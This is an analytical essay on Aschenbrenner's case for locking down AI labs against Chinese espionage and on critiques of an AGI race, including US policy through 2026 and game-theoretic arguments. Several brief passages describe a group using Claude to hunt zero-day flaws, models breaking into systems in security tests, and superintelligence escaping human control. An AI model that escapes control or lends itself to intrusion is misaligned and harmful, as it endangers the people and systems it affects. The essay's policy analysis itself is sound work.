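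Other weaknesses come from the supply chain. Servers contain a chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps running even when the server is off. It connects directly to the rest of the hardware, so whoever controls it can access the server without going through the operating system. ASPEED, a company in Taiwan, makes about 70% of these chips. Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to be targeting the company already, but they give no public evidence that it has succeeded. Many of the transformers, generators and power supplies in American data centres contain Chinese parts, and moving their production to the United States would take years.

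The published evidence that China has penetrated every leading lab is much weaker than "almost certainly" suggests. Harris and Harris cite several public cases, in which Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI secrets for Chinese companies, and another group of hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened customers' data. These cases show that China tries and that large American technology companies sometimes fail to stop it, but not that it has got into every lab.

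The rest of the evidence comes from interviews. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders told Gladstone that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The brothers name no model, date or thief. One researcher recounted a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. A former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew that China had probably penetrated it, but he stressed that he was guessing. Penetration could mean anything from one informant on the staff to a complete copy of the weights.

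The claim may still be true. People with direct knowledge of an espionage case often can't discuss it, and a company may not know that it has been robbed. The redactions could hide strong evidence or very little. The report gives good reason to investigate the labs, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how much China has taken.

Harris and Harris want the government to prepare a secure project before it decides whether to launch one. Their main recommendations are:

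- a new data centre designed from the start to withstand attacks by states, with former special forces soldiers testing the design
- small prototypes, beginning with one to eight chips, that attackers can test before anyone builds the full version
- American production of critical parts, including a replacement for ASPEED's chips
- operations by American intelligence to disrupt rival projects abroad
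- oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked

They would protect the weights at SL5, RAND's highest level, although a former Israeli cyber operative told them that reaching it would be "really hard". They want defences good enough for the United States to identify an attacker and threaten to retaliate, but they don't expect perfect security. The project would include work on controlling the AI, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably would be of little use. But they offer no easy way to reconcile this caution with the speed they consider necessary.

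Government agencies could act on different parts of the same recommendations. An agency worried about spies could start by testing data centres and replacing vulnerable parts, which Harris and Harris recommend whether or not there is ever a national project. An agency worried mainly about losing the race could pursue the new data centre and the operations against foreign projects, a choice more likely to alarm Beijing.

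Harris and Harris of Gladstone credit Aschenbrenner's series, which they call an "influential manifesto", with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and they link to Ivanka Trump's post. But they write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years. While they were preparing a report published in March 2024, before the essays appeared, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalising the most advanced AI research.

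Gladstone's concerns didn't originate with Aschenbrenner, but Gladstone isn't a fully independent check on his claims. Both relied heavily on worried employees at a few labs, and some of the same people may have spoken to both. Harris and Harris also retell the story of Aschenbrenner's dismissal as part of their case.

Gladstone also gives a misleading account of the Commission, describing its recommendation as the high point of growing calls for the government to help in "securing frontier AI research". The Commission had asked for contracts, money and priority in the supply chain. It endorsed only the race, but a reader who learned of its proposal from Gladstone would think that Washington's advisers had endorsed the security argument too.

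### What the government did in 2025 and 2026

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", gives the race much more attention than lab security. Most of it is about removing regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI abroad. It also includes tighter enforcement of the chip controls, which Aschenbrenner had supported.

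In a short passage on lab security, the White House plan recommended that defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence officials work with leading developers to protect their inventions from hackers, insiders and other threats. This is recognisably the problem Aschenbrenner described, but the plan set no required level of protection and no deadline. The White House also encouraged companies to publish the weights of their models, although a company that publishes one model can still guard a better one.

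The plan came closest to his programme in a section on data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House wanted new technical standards to make these sites resistant to the most capable state attackers, roughly the threat for which RAND designed SL5. But the standards applied only to sites where the government would use AI on its own secrets, so a lab could train its next model elsewhere under whatever security it chose.

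In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Despite the comparison, its purpose differed from that of the programme the Commission had requested. The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and train AI models there to speed up research. It did not set AGI as the goal or take over the labs' work. It required vetting and strict cybersecurity for people who use the platform, which were among the measures in Aschenbrenner's lock-down, but it did not extend them to the labs' own offices and training clusters.

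Neither document mentions Aschenbrenner. By the middle of 2025, a president who wanted to outdo China in AI could have drawn on the Commission, the technology companies or a long American habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, and the text of the two documents doesn't distinguish between these influences. At the end of 2026, the deadline for Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 had not yet passed.

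In June 2026 the administration became much more directly involved with the labs. An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

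These steps brought Washington closer to Aschenbrenner's view that an advanced model is a national security asset and that a company shouldn't decide alone what happens to it. They gave officials influence over who may use a finished model. Theft is a separate problem, as is distillation, which three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of that September. Officials who see a model 30 days before its release see it late, after its weights have been on the lab's machines for some time and its researchers have known how to build it for even longer.

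## The objection that the alarm is exaggerated

By 2026 Washington was treating the most advanced models as a national security matter. Critics had argued since the summer of 2024 that the alarm behind this went well beyond the evidence. The strongest version of their case makes three claims, some of which have held up better than others: AGI was not close enough to justify a crash programme, China was not racing to build it, and nobody had shown that Chinese spies had got into the labs.

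### Whether AGI was near

Two months after the essays appeared, Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for Lawfare, that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on several "leaps of faith". He thought researchers might eventually solve every problem he listed, but he expected them to need new tools as well as bigger models, and therefore more time than Aschenbrenner allowed.

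His main objection was that language models could not reason. He thought they matched patterns in their training data and so failed on new problems. A model trained on the statement "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never exceeded 10% for numbers with five or more digits. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that deliberately avoid language, the best model had scored 43% by July 2024, while people averaged 84%.

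He also doubted that labs would find enough good training data. Analysts' middle estimate was that high-quality public data would run out by 2028, and copyright lawsuits might take away some of what the labs already used. Experts have also never written down much of what they know. Aschenbrenner hoped that models could learn from practice, as AlphaGo had. Kannegieter replied that most real work, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end in a clear win or loss that a model can learn from.

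Kannegieter also argued that an automated researcher would soon be useless if it built on its own hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows how quickly errors compound. If a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish only 37% of its projects (0.99^100). At 99.9%, it will finish 90%.

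Recent events have weakened the objection about reasoning the most. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used its model Claude to search largely autonomously for software vulnerabilities. The group, which included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates, found several "zero-day" flaws in a major security product. The product's maker does not yet know about such flaws, so the model could hardly have copied the answer from its training data. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, which a model that constantly made things up could not do.

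These examples count less against his point about AlphaGo. A hacking attempt either works or fails, and the model can usually find out at once, so hacking resembles Go more than most work does. Success at it does not prove that a model can do everything a researcher does. But Kannegieter also cited surveys in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work such as their own by about 2060, and AI has since advanced far faster than that date suggests. The date in Aschenbrenner's forecast had not arrived by December 2026, but the forecast looked much less reckless than it had in August 2024.

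Kannegieter's argument about policy doesn't depend on the details of any model. He feared that leaders who believed a battle for survival was a few years away could justify almost anything. During the Cold War, fear of communism ruined lives in the United States and helped draw it into Vietnam through the "domino theory", the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. With AI, he worried that the government might nationalise labs, shut out foreign researchers or ban some large models. Any of these could hold back the research needed to make AI safe. With an extra decade, researchers could work on safety and governments could build trust.

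This is a good reply to anyone who thinks acting on the alarm would do little harm even if it proved wrong. If AGI were distant, an emergency programme could do lasting damage for nothing. But Kannegieter's critique counts mainly against the deadline and the government project, and is weaker against the case for better security at the labs. He did not argue that companies should leave their models unprotected, and a lab that expected AGI in 2037 could still begin with inexpensive measures and add to them gradually.

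### Whether China was racing

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the evidence that China was racing to build AGI the same day. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the Commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Nothing in the report supported commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was racing too, and Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

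Lovely also found mistakes that made him doubt the commissioners' grasp of the subject. They referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model, although it is a company. They defined AGI sometimes as a system as good as people and sometimes as one better than the best of them. These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist had checked the text closely, but they are not evidence of what Beijing wanted.

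Lovely pointed to a 2017 plan in which the Chinese government set out to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion. He also cited a commercial forecast that the Chinese market would reach $155 billion in 2030 and the American market $224 billion. China's target was only somewhat above the forecast. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have aimed much higher.

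One reader objected that a plan from 2017 was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately thought seven years later. Lovely agreed that it was not the best evidence. He put more weight on the failure of a commission that wanted to show China was racing to find any evidence of it, though he did not claim to know that China was not racing. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

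The Commission's silence in 2024 is strong evidence against a Chinese crash programme already under way, but only weak evidence against a plan to start one. Chinese leaders could have decided to pursue AGI without leaving any public trace, but the all-out effort that Aschenbrenner expected would eventually need enormous data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide.

Most analysts who wrote about Chinese policy in 2026 described a government with priorities other than winning a race to AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that Chinese officials concentrate on getting AI into use at every level of the economy, where they can monitor and steer it. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing doubts that the country with the most powerful model will necessarily dominate. It wants people around the world to use Chinese systems,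 so it promotes cheap models whose weights anyone can download.

China may have made this choice partly out of necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to constraints on Chinese industry as well as to Beijing's policy, and those constraints could ease. Some of the same measures would also suit either goal. Osaji notes that under the latest five-year plan, the central government is taking control of where data centres go, which would help it both to spread AI through the economy and to gather computing power for one huge project. The more than $150 billion that China had put into its chip industry by 2024 could likewise serve either goal.

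Chinese companies look more like competitors in Aschenbrenner's race. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the level of the leading models, Axios reported, and its developer released the weights. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese lab leaders talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". This is close to the step that Aschenbrenner expected to turn AGI into superintelligence.

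Chinese officials had also begun to discuss the dangers of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may see the piece as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, people at the top of the Chinese system were evidently thinking about AI more advanced than inexpensive chatbots.

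Two months earlier, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had written in the journal of China's internet regulator that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service that Aschenbrenner thought the labs could not withstand. He thought such models could quickly find large numbers of software flaws, and so endanger China's critical infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen did not say anyone had used either model against China.

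Chen's article is good evidence that the head of Chinese intelligence pays attention to particular American models and regards their abilities as a security problem. It does little to establish a race to AGI, because a government can be alarmed by a rival's hacking tools without planning to build superintelligence. Chen listed six kinds of risk, beginning with threats to the Party's political control. He also criticised foreign export controls and closed models, and presented AI as a good that poorer countries should share. A day later, the regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance rather than law and identifies "loss of control" as a core risk.

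Aschenbrenner agreed with much of what Lovely said about 2024. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Situational Awareness, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet" ("AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for convinced that AGI is coming). He called this the "saving grace" of the situation. In the chapter on China, he admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions.

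Aschenbrenner disagreed with the critics about how long China would go without making a full effort. He compared China to Google at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out and OpenAI seemed far ahead. Google had not yet put its full effort into large language models, but a year and a half later it was a serious rival. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to change course in the same way once AI began to automate software engineering and companies planned trillion-dollar data centres. Because strong security takes years to build, he wanted the labs to start before anyone could prove that China was racing.

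Lovely objected to acting on a threat that nobody had documented, since fear of a mysterious enemy can justify cutting any corner. Both positions are reasonable. An undocumented threat can be reason enough to protect a lab's weights, and that protection would also keep out criminals and rival companies. It is a much worse reason for the government to pay for a race, especially if doing so might persuade Beijing to join.

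China would have a reason to steal AI research even if it were not racing to AGI. A method that makes models cheaper to train or run would be valuable to a country that wants to put AI into every factory and export it. But the critics have weakened the case for expecting an all-out espionage campaign. If jacquesthibs is right that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, they have strong commercial reasons to catch up. Aschenbrenner, however, expected Beijing to take extreme measures because superintelligence would decide the military contest, and that reasoning would not yet persuade anyone who doubted superintelligence.

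Much of the American debate has lacked such distinctions. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people in the AI industry kept telling him they were not China experts before citing China to defend American strategy. He then interviewed a dozen China experts.

### Whether anyone had shown that spies were inside

Aschenbrenner quotes a remark about nightly downloads that the investor Marc Andreessen made in March 2024, during an argument on the social network X about a different question, whether companies should publish their AI models.

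Andreessen accused another investor, Vinod Khosla, of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project. According to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024), Andreessen replied that the comparison would require measures such as strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. He wrote that OpenAI had nothing of the kind and that Chinese agents could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops.

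Andreessen concluded from this that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. He then replied to his own post, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He added that AI was mathematics, not a nuclear weapon, and that companies and independent developers should be free to pursue it. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, reports that Andreessen did not want the government to intervene and was attacking OpenAI's turn towards secrecy.

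Andreessen meant to refute the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb by showing that it led to an absurd conclusion. If the comparison held, the government would have to take over OpenAI, and he thought it plainly should not. Aschenbrenner accepted the comparison and wanted something like the government project that Andreessen had offered as a joke. He quoted Andreessen's passage about spies without the posts around it, so his readers could not tell that Andreessen rejected the argument it belonged to.

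Andreessen does not seem to have thought the labs were secure. Five weeks earlier, he had used almost the same example in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), an interview for Conversations with Tyler. He said it was easy to steal a software company's code because a thief could hire the cleaning staff to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning. He was arguing that companies should publish their code, because many outsiders can then find and fix its flaws, whereas a thief who steals hidden code gets a list of them.

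That reasoning works for software whose safety should not depend on secrecy. It doesn't answer Aschenbrenner, who wanted to keep weights secret because the weights themselves are valuable. Publishing them would remove the risk of theft only because everyone, including the would-be thief, would already have them.

Andreessen's quotation therefore supports the view that large technology companies are easy to steal from, which others in the dispute shared. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets, and Khosla thought the government should help protect the most advanced AI. None of them offered evidence that China had stolen the company's secrets. Andreessen invests in technology companies and had no inside knowledge of Chinese intelligence operations.

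Aschenbrenner's other evidence has the same gap. Situational Awareness lists operations by hackers and intelligence agencies against targets other than AI labs, such as breaking into iPhones with only a phone number and taking 22 million security clearance files from the US government. These show what states can do when they try. He had also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on a paper about Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. If so, a Chinese company was seeking those researchers' knowledge through ordinary recruitment.

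The critics are right that Andreessen asserted complete penetration without proving it, and that Gladstone repeated the claim without proof. But the lack of proof is weaker evidence against espionage than against a race, because a crash programme needs buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, while a good spy leaves nothing for them to find. A lab deciding how much to spend on security has to weigh how likely a theft is and how much damage it would do, without waiting for a confirmed case.

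### The author's fund

Much of what Aschenbrenner reported about the labs was testimony, so critics asked what he stood to gain. The investment fund he launched alongside the essays, also called Situational Awareness, bet on AI's likely winners and against industries that might fall behind. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel for the launch, he said investors might make a hundred times their money if the market suddenly took AGI seriously.

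The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, according to Goldman. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund had $45 billion in assets at its peak, with a staff of eight, and that Aschenbrenner announced a 439% return for the first half of 2026. In late July of that year, it lost roughly $35 billion in two weeks, according to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*.

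The fund had borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets. When AI shares fell, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell much of its share portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) summarises a letter in which the fund told investors that it had lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year. These figures are consistent, since $100 invested at the start of January would have grown to about $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September.

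The fund's collapse is weak evidence about AGI or Chinese spies. A fund can fail because it borrowed too much, even if its managers were right about a technology, and its earlier gains might have come from luck or other investors' enthusiasm.

Critics accuse Aschenbrenner of turning warnings about AI into a sales pitch. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of his stoking a race with China or using excitement about AGI to raise money. Another thought he either had stopped worrying that AI might destroy humanity or was being disingenuous. Some people in AI safety, the field he came from, felt he had sold out.

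Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner, described Aschenbrenner's fund as a "theory of change", a way to be taken seriously in the financial world by backing his forecast with money. According to a spokesperson, Aschenbrenner had put almost all his own wealth into it. That is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't make him right, and it also gave him more to gain from persuading others.

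His financial interest is clearest in the forecast of rapid progress and enormous spending, which would raise the price of the shares he owned. It is less clear in the security argument. A strict lockdown would slow research and raise the labs' costs, and a government project might leave less profit for private investors. He also says his memo on OpenAI's security predates the fund. But the threat from China made the whole story more urgent, which probably attracted investors.

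Critics of the alarm had interests too. Andreessen made his living from technology investments and was defending developers' freedom from government control. Almost everyone in the March 2024 dispute had a financial stake, but that is not enough to refute their arguments. A reader can check Google DeepMind's published security level, or how fast AI has improved, without trusting Aschenbrenner. His interest is a reason to look for a second source for claims that only he reported, such as how many people inside the labs could see their most important methods.

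## The objection that the argument speeds up the race

Kannegieter and Lovely thought the danger from China was exaggerated, while other critics worried that Aschenbrenner might help to create it. These critics argued that if American officials decide China is racing to superintelligence, they will start racing too, and Chinese officials who notice will have a good reason to join in. Aschenbrenner wrote as if a Chinese effort and an American government project were coming regardless of what he said. The critics replied that he was making both more likely by telling people in power to expect them.

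### National survival or human survival

Political scientists call it securitisation when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, the audience agrees, and measures that would normally be unthinkable start to seem necessary. The size of the danger alone doesn't determine whether this happens. The US government responded to Islamist terrorism with mass surveillance and detention without trial, but never responded to white nationalist terrorism on that scale.

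In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to make the great powers treat something as a threat to all of humanity. His cases included nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Some attempts, such as those on biological weapons and the ozone hole, succeeded at least in part. Sears found that attempts tended to fail when governments thought mainly of national survival, because each government then feared its rivals more than the danger they all shared.

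Within weeks of the essays' release, critics applied this theory to Aschenbrenner. By one count, he used the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. He worried about China stealing an automated researcher more than about the runaway progress that such a system might set off. The critics feared that once officials saw AI as a matter of national survival, the security agencies would take charge, safety researchers would lose influence, and any proposal to slow down would look like surrender.

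This objection is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety work. He assumes that a government can mobilise people through fear of China and then, once it is ahead, persuade the same people to wait six months. The critics doubt that a security establishment built to win the race would pause even with a lead.

Sears's cases are weaker evidence that the way people talk about a danger causes failure to deal with it. The United States and the Soviet Union were already becoming rivals in 1946, when they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. Their rivalry could explain both the talk of national security and the failure. Counting words also gives an incomplete picture of Aschenbrenner, who devotes a chapter to the problem of controlling superintelligence.

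The best-documented effects of race talk so far are inside the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. That year OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

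Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks this bargain fails to achieve even its own aim, because a lead gained through deregulation doesn't last. He points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also cites scholars who challenge the whole idea of an arms race, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) treats the race as largely a story, and a dangerous one because governments that believe it may make it true.

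Much of what Abiri describes would probably have happened without Aschenbrenner, because politicians already wanted to beat China. His security programme would also be among the strictest regulation any software industry has faced, so a government that deregulates in order to win is rejecting half of his advice. The Commission did much the same when it called for a Manhattan Project but not for secure labs. The critics still have a point, because an author who urges officials to race and to take burdensome precautions should expect some of them to race without the precautions.

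### What might alert Beijing

Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his essays might themselves draw China's attention to AGI. Aschenbrenner called it a difficult trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. The political commentator Richard Hanania thought this missed the real risk. In his view, if American policymakers came to see AI mainly as a security issue, Chinese officials would pick up the idea from them, even if no one in Beijing read the essays.

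He gave several examples of China adopting foreign ideas, including communism itself and the one-child policy, which drew on Western fears about overpopulation. His main comparison was with biotechnology. China restricts surrogacy more than the United States does, although some Western supporters of genetic enhancement had predicted that China, free of Christian scruples, would soon breed a generation of geniuses. When the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, ethicists in the West protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

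Hanania explained this with a distinction from political science. Officials can follow a "logic of consequences" and work out which policy would best serve their goals, or follow a "logic of appropriateness" and look at what people in similar positions are doing. He thought Chinese officials mostly followed the second logic, and that they had not pursued genetic enhancement because no other government was pursuing it.

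His argument can be set out as four cases, depending on what China does and on whether researchers can make AGI safe while developing it quickly:

| | Safety is achievable at speed | Safety is not achievable at speed |
|---|---|---|
| China pays little attention to AGI | Keep building, for the benefits | The United States can slow down by itself |
| China makes AGI a priority | Secure the labs and race, as Aschenbrenner proposes | Seek a deal with Beijing, or join a race that may doom everyone |

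Whichever column is right, the United States is better off in the top row. Drawing China's attention to AGI therefore has a downside, even if Aschenbrenner is right about everything else.

The objection's weak point is its assumption that China would wait for a cue from Washington. The one-child policy shows that Western ideas can influence Beijing, but Chinese leaders don't need an American security doctrine to notice a technology that more than a billion people use. When China's security minister warned about American hacking models in September 2026, he was reacting to what the models could do, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted. Hanania's case was also strongest for very short timelines. He argued that if superintelligence was two or three years away, China had little time left to start a crash programme and might let those years pass without starting one if nobody alerted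 it.

Hanania still called better security at the labs "low hanging fruit". He suggested that the best course might be to introduce it quietly, without announcing a national emergency, in case China did begin an espionage campaign.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the Commission's proposal, that racing would be a mistake even if China fully recognized the importance of AGI. This is a stronger claim than Hanania's. They adopt two assumptions from advocates of racing: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They don't try to show that either assumption is true. A reader who rejects them can dismiss the paper's warning but also loses this reason to race.

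Under these assumptions the advantage has to arrive suddenly. If superintelligence improved a country's forces only gradually, rivals would have time to build their own and keep up. The advantage also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since America can't impose its will on a country that can still destroy several American cities. China and Russia would therefore have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence well before it was finished.

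Lab security then creates a dilemma. If Chinese spies can get into the project, they can take its research, and China keeps pace while the United States pays for the work. If they can't get in, China faces permanent defeat and may decide to attack. Katzke and Futerman think it might try a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with full nuclear war. They add that a highly secure project would probably be concentrated in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in one attack.

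They see three ways the United States might avoid the dilemma and reject all of them:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay hidden. They think this very unlikely, because China could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
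- China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But then the race would be very close, and the safety margin that supporters of a fast American project promise would not exist.

Aschenbrenner's programme fits the second half of the dilemma. He wants tightly secured labs and a long lead, the combination most likely to convince Beijing that it is about to lose permanently. He knew this and accepted the risk of war in order to win, whereas Katzke and Futerman consider that risk a reason not to start the race.

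Espionage can partly succeed. China might steal enough to stay a year behind, which would leave it worried but not desperate. An attack would also be a huge gamble. Chinese leaders would need to know that superintelligence was close, that they could destroy enough of the project to matter, and that the Americans would hold back afterwards. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. This shows that people playing national leaders find the reasoning persuasive, but they weren't risking the destruction of real cities.

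The dilemma implies that securing the labs makes war more likely, because a rival that can catch up by stealing has less reason to attack. That doesn't make leaks desirable on balance, since they could also put dangerous models in the hands of more people, and two evenly matched rivals would both feel pressure to cut corners.

If the United States avoided war, it would still face two other dangers. A system that could defeat every other military would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden progress needed to produce it would leave little time to learn how to control it. If its makers did control it, a small group of Americans would hold overwhelming power over the rest of the country, including the institutions the race was supposed to defend.

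### A game of trust

Sears argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every state, because no state can survive without people. Katzke and Futerman agree, but show that a government could accept this and still race. Suppose American leaders think that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will fail to control it, which would be a disaster. If they hold back, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider just as disastrous whether or not China controls it. They will choose the 10% risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would make holding back the safer choice.

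Many people assume that such an agreement would collapse because each side would cheat. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

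| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

The printed table matches this argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair. In the usual order, with the row player first, a country that held back while the other raced would get 2, and the racer would get 0. Holding back would then be best whatever the other side did, so there would be no dilemma.

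Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China holds back. The expected payoffs for the United States are:

- holding back: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*
- racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). With these payoffs, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

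The numbers are only an illustration, however, and the result depends heavily on them. Changing one payoff at a time, for both countries, gives very different thresholds:

| Payoffs | Chance of Chinese restraint above which the United States should hold back |
|---|---|
| As above | 11% |
| Holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0 | 58% |
| Holding back alone is worth −100 | 93% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50% |
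| Racing alone is worth 11 | No chance is high enough |

The last row is the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the United States could win alone, keep control and use its power well will value racing alone above 10, and no inspection regime will change that person's mind. Katzke and Futerman set that value at 2 because they expect a lone winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. They set the payoff for holding back alone at 0, only one point below a mutual race, because they consider a mutual race almost as bad as defeat. Aschenbrenner would dispute both numbers, and the game can't settle who is right.

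Even two governments that both preferred restraint would need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman draw on research showing that countries often reject arms control because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that have both civilian and military uses and are used throughout the economy, so they expect a treaty on AI in general to fail. They think a treaty on superintelligence projects is more promising, because such a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see and that could be kept apart from the computers running military systems.

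That distinction has become harder to draw because, in 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence were also the ones whose models wrote software and answered questions for ordinary customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, and that the world does not have decades this time. Strict secrecy at the labs could make this verification even harder.

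### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different way to avoid a race. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same fear as *The Manhattan Trap*, that a country would act to stop a rival from taking a decisive lead. But they think this could create stability, because great powers have little reason to bid for dominance if they know that rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

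The sabotage could begin with spies and bribed insiders who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance, so that a small act of sabotage doesn't grow into a war. They oppose an American Manhattan Project because it would invite such sabotage.

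Some critics who raise this objection still want good security, but mainly against terrorists and criminals. They argue that terrorists can't be deterred in the way states can, and that one group with a capable model might use it to make a biological weapon. They therefore want labs to keep model weights away from such groups, and governments to track advanced chips for the same reason.

This proposal makes the highest level of lab security look risky. RAND's SL5 is meant to stop theft by the most capable states, but many of the same defences would also block quiet sabotage, leaving a frightened rival with only violent options. Gladstone considered much the same danger but reached the opposite conclusion. Its investigators found that an attacker might disable a data centre cheaply, and they wanted that weakness fixed so that an American project could go ahead.

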